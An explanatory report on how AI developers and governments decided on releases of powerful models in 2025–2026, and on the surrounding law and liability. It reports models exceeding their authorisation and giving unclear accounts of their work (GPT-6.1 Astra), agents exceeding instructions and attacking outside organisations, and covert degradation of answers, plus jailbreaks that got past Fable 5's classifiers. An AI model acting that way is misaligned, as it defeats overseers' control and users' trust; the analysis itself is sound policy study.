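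Critics could check some of these claims. Anthropic published technical details of flaws that the maintainers had already repaired. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text that nobody can practically use to recover the text. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had them in April. This answers much of EFF's complaint about GPT-2, because Anthropic could prove that the danger was real without showing attackers which flaws to target. Outsiders still had to trust the company about the total number of flaws.

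The company also published a system card of more than 240 pages, although most readers could not use the model. In it, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. None of the policy's thresholds covers hacking, the main reason for withholding the model. So Anthropic made its most cautious release decision outside the procedure it had written for such decisions. The people who made the decision deserve credit for it, but an outsider who had studied the policy could not have predicted it.

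Outside testers, including government bodies, examined the model for hacking, loss of control, manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also reported that late in the evaluation it had found oversights of its own that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and that it was not confident it had found them all.

The choice of partners raises a question of fairness, because large technology companies could repair their products early while a small firm that wrote its own software had to wait. A reasonable defence of starting with the large companies is that their products are so widely used that many other people benefited too. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic later added power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers, each of which had to meet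 its security requirements. In October it replaced the arrangement with a three-tier access programme that security teams can apply to.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. By 9 June it had decided that its safeguards were strong enough, and it released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to the partners who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 went to the public with a set of classifiers that detect dangerous requests. If someone asks Fable 5 about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. The same happens when someone appears to be collecting answers in bulk to train a rival model.

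Before the launch, outsiders in a bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI did make progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic released the model anyway, reasoning that nobody can rule out such jailbreaks completely, but that it could make them slow and costly enough to catch. It also admitted making the filters overly broad so that it could release sooner. The filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though a biologist would have encountered them much more often.

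The first controversy was about a different safeguard. Within hours of the launch, readers found a paragraph in the 319-page system card about requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic would deliberately make Fable 5's answers to these requests worse without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for others. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible.

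Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the limit, because outsiders might otherwise have taken months to discover it. But disclosing a restriction in a long technical document does not make it clear to users. An engineer who received a weakened answer had no reason to consult a system card, and could have built something on bad advice.

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 three days after its launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to phrase requests so that the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring government permission before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality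 immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The suspension was therefore Anthropic's response to an export control order, though the company did not accept that the bypass justified the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model the company tried could also write the demonstration. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as calling the jailbreaks "simple".

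Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak may get some of these probably harmless requests through without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic says that Amazon's technique did only that. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

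The government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, after 18 days. Customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models.

Most of the public detail about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing it was minor. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original release looks defensible, but the government may have had concerns it did not publish. More clearly, hosted access let Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 from every customer at once and return it with a new filter.

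Anthropic's other response was to propose a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, because other models could do the same things. It might score higher on the third if it was as simple as Anthropic said. A common scale would at least have shown whether Anthropic and the government disagreed about the facts or about how much those facts mattered.

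### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

The dispute also affected OpenAI. In June, at the government's request, it limited a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners that officials had approved. Gold quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it was treating the model as its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It first gave access to a limited set of organisations and planned to include paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a smaller group of testers. Outside bodies including AISI, Irregular, SecureBio and Apollo Research had tested the model, and OpenAI published the system card on the day of the release. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon later in September, also with restricted access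 at first.

OpenAI and Anthropic had thus arrived at much the same arrangement. Each kept one version of a powerful model for approved security specialists and sold a filtered version to everyone else. This gives the public most of the model's ordinary usefulness, but safety depends heavily on the filters, because the underlying model still has the dangerous abilities.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about the work it had done. She did not specify whether its accounts of that work were false or only vague. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports her explanation of the difficulty, which is that OpenAI wants a model to respect its limits but also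 to keep working when a task becomes hard, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models.

The two aims conflict because an obstacle can also be a boundary. A model that cannot open a file might have the wrong password, which it should correct, or it might not have permission to read the file. A model that gives up easily will fail at tasks where it only needs to correct a mistake, but it will seldom break rules when it lacks permission. Training it to persist helps it complete those tasks but makes it more dangerous when access is forbidden.

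OpenAI released a model at its highest cyber risk level, then withheld the next version because of how that version behaved. The two decisions are compatible because filters protect better against dangerous user requests than against a model that oversteps while doing legitimate work. When a model oversteps in this way, the user's request looks harmless, so a filter on requests wouldn't block it.

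The public had much less information about this decision than about Mythos Preview. Neither CBS News nor Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports any test scores, so readers could not tell how far the model fell short or what would count as good enough. The Wall Street Journal also broke the story before OpenAI commented. The timing gives some reason to look for other motives, because OpenAI's chief executive was calling for an industry slowdown and executives were to meet President Trump the next day. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned launch. By December AISI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

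### Shorter tests and missing documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to test o3 before its planned release. Testers had about six months for GPT-4 two years earlier, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. People also complained that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released.

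OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. It also said the versions it tested were essentially the same as the released ones. The point about automation is fair, because a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team several weeks. But automation does not help with dangers that nobody has written a test for yet, and experts tend to find these when they have time to explore. To judge a test, a reader needs to know how long people had and how they used the time.

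In other cases from 2025, developers released models before publishing safety documentation, or without it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the earlier release was experimental, although it had already opened the model to free users. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August, after safety researchers at rival companies criticised the omission.

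The labels "experimental" and "not a frontier model" may both be accurate. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, and a full system card for every minor update would waste effort. But the developer chooses the label, and in both cases the label determined whether the developer's usual promise applied. People who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first week were exposed to the same model whatever Google called the release. Anthropic, by contrast, published a full system card for Mythos Preview without offering the model to the public.

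### How outsiders have scored the companies

Several groups have tried to measure companies' conduct across many releases. Their scores are useful, but each group measures something slightly different.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves, and how people use them. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from the index adding harder indicators and companies it had not assessed before. The score measures only disclosure, so a company with poor safeguards could score well by describing them in detail.

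The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring safety itself. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, gathers evidence on companies and asks a panel of experts to grade them. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems far more capable than people.

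These grades depend on what the experts think a company ought to do. Someone who doubts that such systems are coming would give less weight to the plans. The Institute also campaigns, which is a reason to read its choice of questions carefully. A low grade can also mean a company did not answer the Institute's survey. But the panel can consider whether a safeguard is any good, which a checklist of disclosures cannot do.

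*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had agreed to between July 2023 and July 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and reporting on what their models can do. The researchers used a detailed rubric to score what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

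A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. The company may still have protected its weights, and it may have good reasons not to publish details that could help thieves. The 16 companies also do very different work, so a chip maker and a chatbot company may not have the same duties under the same promise. The method's strength is that the researchers judged companies by standards the companies had accepted themselves. The results support the researchers' recommendation that a company should say, when it makes a promise, how outsiders can verify that the promise was kept.

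OpenAI leads this ranking and shares the top grade in the Safety Index, even though the Financial Times had reported that the company was cutting its testing time. The findings are compatible because the scores cover many practices over a long period, while the newspaper described one that might never appear in a company's published documents.

### The decisions that stay private

All of this evidence is limited to decisions that outsiders hear about. A company has good reason to announce a delay that makes it look careful and little reason to announce that it skipped a test. If every developer behaved this way, the public record would look responsible even if the industry were careless. The record can also make a company look less careful than it is, because the company may quietly fix or abandon a dangerous model. Leaks reveal some of the missing decisions, but they depend on someone inside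 the company being willing to talk.

The cases also don't show what would have happened if the developers had decided differently. Nobody knows how many attacks Anthropic prevented by giving defenders Mythos Preview first, or whether anyone would have misused Fable 5 during the time it was unavailable. The five main cases come from only two companies, both of which publish more about their decisions than many competitors do, so they are better evidence of what a careful decision can look like than of how developers usually decide.

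| Model | What the developer found | Who got access, and with which safeguards | Who checked from outside | What the developer published | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Convincing text that people might use for fake news or spam | Everyone, one size at a time over nine months; no control over published weights | Four research partners | Paper, progress reports and a model card | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
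| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Thousands of serious software flaws | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations, for cybersecurity only | Government bodies and other testers | Full system card; details of some repaired flaws | Anthropic widened access and released a filtered model of the same class in June |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Abilities of the same class, with filters it judged strong enough | The public; a weaker model answers risky requests | Bug bounty, red-teaming firms and AISI; CAISI during the suspension | System card of 319 pages, with a hidden limit disclosed inside | Anthropic made the limit visible; an export order led to a suspension from 12 June to 1 July |
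| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyber abilities that OpenAI treated as Critical | Selected organisations, then the public; filters on hacking | AISI, Irregular, SecureBio, Apollo Research and others | System card on the day, revised three times that month | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month, after agents exceeded their instructions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Problems with staying within its authorisation and reporting its work | No public release | No outside test reported | A short statement, after a newspaper report | AISI was testing a successor by December |

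## Who has the authority to decide, and who answers for harm?

People who agree about a model's risks often disagree about whether its developer, an outside auditor or a government should make the final decision about it. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for every customer. In September, OpenAI alone decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Someone who thinks both decisions were wise can still object to who made them.

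### The developer, an auditor or the state

Developers don't need permission to release general-purpose models in the United States or the EU. Supporters of this arrangement argue that the developer knows the model best and can act fastest. Others would let the developer decide but have an independent auditor check the decision, and some would let a government stop the release.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare similar options for the related decision of how widely accessible a given model should be. They find that self-classification by developers is fast but lacks independent verification, while legal thresholds carry authority but are coarse and slow to change. They prefer to have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify each classification against published evidence, but add that the options can be combined.

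A draft US law shows what auditing might involve. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the largest developers would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they follow it. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Before each release, these developers would also have to disclose which risks they assessed, what they found and how they responded.

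Under this draft, the auditor checks whether a company has kept its own promises, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily. The audits also follow the calendar instead of the release schedule, so Norrland could publish Heron's weights in September and not discuss them with an auditor until December.

Proposals for state control differ mainly in when the government could step in. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That power would come too late for an open-weight model once people had downloaded the files.

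### The argument after GPT-6.1 Astra

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praised OpenAI's decision but argued that no private company should decide whether each more capable model is safe enough for the public. Companies earn more when they have the best model on the market, and some of OpenAI's users promised to switch to Anthropic because of the delay. Even if OpenAI stayed careful, its competitors might use the delay to get ahead. Jackson also distrusted OpenAI in particular, because its agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations and the company had apparently taken weeks to tell Australian officials about one of the attacks.

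The point about incentives is the most important because it would apply even to a company with a perfect record. But it does not show that a government would decide better, and critics of state control give four main reasons to doubt that it would.

The first doubt is whether outsiders have the **expertise** to decide. A reader replied to Jackson that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. Developers do know far more about a model than outsiders, since they watched it through training and have usually tested it for longer. However, a drug company also knows its product better than the regulator does, and it still needs approval to sell it. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared a possible system of government clearance for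 AI models to review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

In *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es, the founder of the web software Drupal argues for regulating AI more like cars than like drugs. He once wanted an FDA for software but changed his mind because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, while people put a general-purpose model to countless uses. With cars, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular choice. For AI, the developer would answer for testing and release, the operator for what the system may do without approval, and users for deliberate misuse.

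He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. This test puts the burden of proof on the state, whereas requiring a safety case puts it on the developer. The difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as having Critical cyber abilities because it could not rule them out. A government that needed clear evidence of catastrophic danger might have had to allow that release without safeguards, while one that required a convincing safety case could have stopped it.

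A second doubt is about **speed**. If the best closed models are about four months ahead of the best open ones, as Epoch AI estimated in May, a 30-day review uses up about a quarter of that lead. It also delays security teams that want the model for defence. The delay may be worthwhile, since some testers of GPT-4 needed two months to find its dangerous abilities. The June letter to Anthropic also shows that a government can act within days of a launch, though it did not publish the evidence behind its decision.

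Critics also worry about **capture**, in which the companies under review shape the rules in their own favour. A large developer can hire lawyers and testers and wait out a month's delay more easily than a university group can. The opposite danger is that officials use reviews to punish companies they dislike. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would help against both dangers.

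The last doubt is about **competition with China**. A US block delays only the companies that US law can reach, so it could let Chinese developers catch up. Representative Erin Houchin, quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, warned that America should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Her objection is to conflicting state laws, so it supports a single federal rule at least as well as it supports no rule. The strength of the wider argument depends on the danger. If criminals could use an equivalent Chinese model, blocking the American one protects fewer people. But if a model tends to exceed its authority while doing ordinary work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, a competitor's release does not make it safer to use.

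### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving the decision to developers can also be a problem when none of them is greedy or careless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described why in 2016 in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement, the group will take the action more often than it should, even if all the members want what is best for the world. This is because the action happens as soon as the most optimistic member approves.

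Suppose five developers have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and releasing any one of the models would do serious harm. Each developer tests carefully but has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases its model. With ten developers, that chance would be 65%.

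Giving every developer a veto creates the reverse problem. If the models are safe and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging them dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block a useful technology. The table compares several rules under the same assumptions.

| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that nobody gets a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can release | 41% | 0.001% |
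| At least three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| A single regulator, which also errs 10% of the time | 10% | 10% |

Majority voting does best because a wrong decision requires three simultaneous mistakes. The regulator does worse than the majority but is much safer than letting any developer act alone. If the developers keep the decision but the regulator can block any release, the chance of a dangerous release falls from 41% to about 4% (10% of 41%). However, the regulator also has about a 10% chance of blocking a safe release.

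These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. But they use many of the same benchmarks and hire the same outside testers, so they may all overlook the same danger. Voting helps only when the developers have looked at different evidence. If their errors always coincided, the chance of a dangerous release would be 10% under every rule in the table except the regulator's, where it would depend on the regulator's own errors.

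Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages members of a group from acting alone. One way to follow it is to treat others' restraint as evidence that acting may be a mistake. If Norrland is ready to release Heron and learns that four competitors have held back similar models, it should consider that it may be the one that is mistaken. But the competitors might have held back for commercial reasons, so Norrland would need to know why they did. Developers who agree among themselves to delay products may also breach competition law, which is one reason to have a government or an independent body organise the exchange of information.

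The curse matters most for published weights because a developer cannot recall them, whereas it can later reverse a mistaken decision to open hosted access or to withhold a model.

### Federal review in the United States

The US government chose voluntary review when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he attributed American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

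The order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that one early version would have made the review compulsory. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to set the threshold for which models qualify. The order also gives federal agencies a role in choosing the trusted partners. It states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, clearance or permits for new models.

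Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) calls this the first direct use of export controls on model weights. The letter imposing them had much the same effect as refusing a licence. The government could already block a release in practice, but only with a law designed for sales abroad. The letter gave developers no guidance on when the government might do so.

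Officials finished the detailed framework for the reviews at the start of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day but would not describe its contents. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it. Developers did not have to disclose whether they took part or what the government found. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, but the public could not find out what the review covered. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the government to publish the framework.

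Some secrecy is justified, because a benchmark for hacking could help people train a model to hack. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the steps of the review, the deadlines and the consequences of a bad result. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published.

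On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes a one-page text that commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". He then put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed the appointment but said it was still unclear whether Clayton's role included setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

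The accord goes further than the executive order by calling for outside audits. But it does not give the government a role in approving releases, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were complying.

The government office with the most relevant experience is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the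 administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there.

Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics feared that the government would alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell which side is right. The centre's condition also weakens the case for relying on voluntary review, because a developer could cooperate fully and still get only a superficial review.

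### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November to make review compulsory. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a powerful model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, along with information on its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help people make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

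A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, so the review would work much like a permit. But the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The deadline would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency might let models through before finishing its review. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace the government because they lack its capacity and security clearances. He has also called for more staff and money at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

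Under the bill, the NSA would look for abilities that help people build weapons or attack computers, so the bill might not have covered GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authority.

House leaders referred the bill to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, thinks a bill on AI could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if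 every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

### What the law already demands at release

The EU and some US states already impose binding duties on developers, mostly testing and documentation. None of the laws compared here requires a permit for a general-purpose model.

The **EU AI Act** has the most direct requirement to test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and keep technical documentation. These duties also cover open-weight models, although the Act exempts less powerful open models from some of the paperwork. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of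 its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the EU can block a model, but it does so after release.

The Act's Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework that sets out which risks it would accept, and releases a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. It explains this judgement in a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, which does not have to approve the report before the launch. The developer must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

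Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

**California's SB 53** is mainly a disclosure law. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, so the law covers some unreleased models.

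SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not prescribe a test or a pass mark. If Norrland were large enough, California could penalise it for falsely claiming to have run the tests in its own framework, even if nobody had been hurt.

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments replaced that rule with duties close to California's, so the final law mostly requires documents. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. They must also register with the state, but registration only identifies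 the company and does not approve individual models.

The deleted rule would have given New York a legal standard for releasing a model. The amended law instead leaves the developer to decide how much risk is too much. Developers could reasonably complain that the deleted rule's phrase "unreasonable risk" was vague, but courts apply similarly open standards to doctors and engineers.

**Illinois' SB 315** appears to follow the same pattern as the other two state laws and to add an independent audit. The audit's value will depend on whether auditors can question a weak safety framework or only check that the developer followed it.

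| Law | Test | Document | Outside audit | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Required for models with systemic risk | Technical documentation; a model report under the code | No general audit; the code normally requires independent evaluators | None, but the Commission can order a recall |
| California SB 53 | Only what the developer's own framework contains | Published framework and a report at each release | None; developers disclose any outside evaluation | None |
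| New York RAISE Act | Only what the developer's own framework contains | Published framework and disclosures | None | None; developers register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently left to the developer's framework | Safety framework | Apparently required | None |

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous, although the National Law Review found several parts of that effort stalled in May. The draft Great American AI Act would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. It would introduce federal audits in exchange, but those would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

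### Negligence and defective products

If a release causes harm, a court may have to decide who pays. In negligence law, liability depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. Under product liability law, a company may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful.

Judge Learned Hand set out an influential test of reasonable care in a 1947 American case about a runaway barge. Under this test, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose Norrland could have supplied a confirmation step for payments, switched on by default, for €100,000 a year. If the step would have prevented 40 thefts of €9,000 in an average year, it would have saved €360,000, and leaving it out looks negligent. If it had cost €500,000 a year, leaving it out would look reasonable. Courts seldom do the calculation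 so literally, but they do compare the burden of a precaution with the danger.

Following industry custom is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable because the boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugboat owners supplied radios. By the same reasoning, a court could find three days of testing inadequate even if every AI developer tested for three days. Published guidance would be useful evidence of what a careful developer does. If a developer ignored its own safety policy, the policy could become evidence against it, which gives developers a reason to follow their policies but also to word them vaguely.

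The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

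If Heron ran inside a health app and produced instructions for a patient to take a dangerous dose, the patient could claim against the company that sells the app. If Heron itself was defective, the patient could also claim against Norrland as the maker of a component. Norrland's test results might help show that Heron was safe, but thorough testing would not excuse a defective model. Norrland would have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though EU countries may remove that defence. Norrland could also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control.

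The directive would do little for the bakery. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses such as stolen money. Courts in common-law countries are also reluctant to award negligence damages to strangers who have lost only money. The bakery's best claim is probably against Brask, with which it has a contract.

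The directive does not cover free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a small model would usually be exempt. A company that builds such a model into a product it sells would be liable for the product as a whole. Norrland could not count on the exemption for Heron's weights, because publishing them might be part of its business.

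American law is less settled, since courts have often treated software as a service or as speech rather than as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

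### *Raine v. OpenAI*

A California lawsuit raises the question of how much testing a developer owes the public. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. They claim that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had a defective design, and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger and acted negligently.

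According to the complaint, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May 2024 to come a day before a Google event. The parents allege that this compressed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who had asked for more time for red teaming. They also allege that OpenAI tested the model's responses to single questions, although the danger lay in long conversations. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they alleged that OpenAI had also loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm.

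In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam Raine's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that GPT-4o had undergone mental-health testing before release. At the end of 2025, no court had yet tested the claims in the case at trial.

To win the negligence claim, the parents would have to show that a careful developer would have tested for longer, and that more testing would probably have led OpenAI to change the model in a way that prevented the death. Proving only that the testing was rushed would not be enough. The defective design claim depends less on how long OpenAI tested than on whether it could have built a safer product at a reasonable cost, so OpenAI could lose that claim even if its testing had been careful.

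### Can liability make "responsible" precise?

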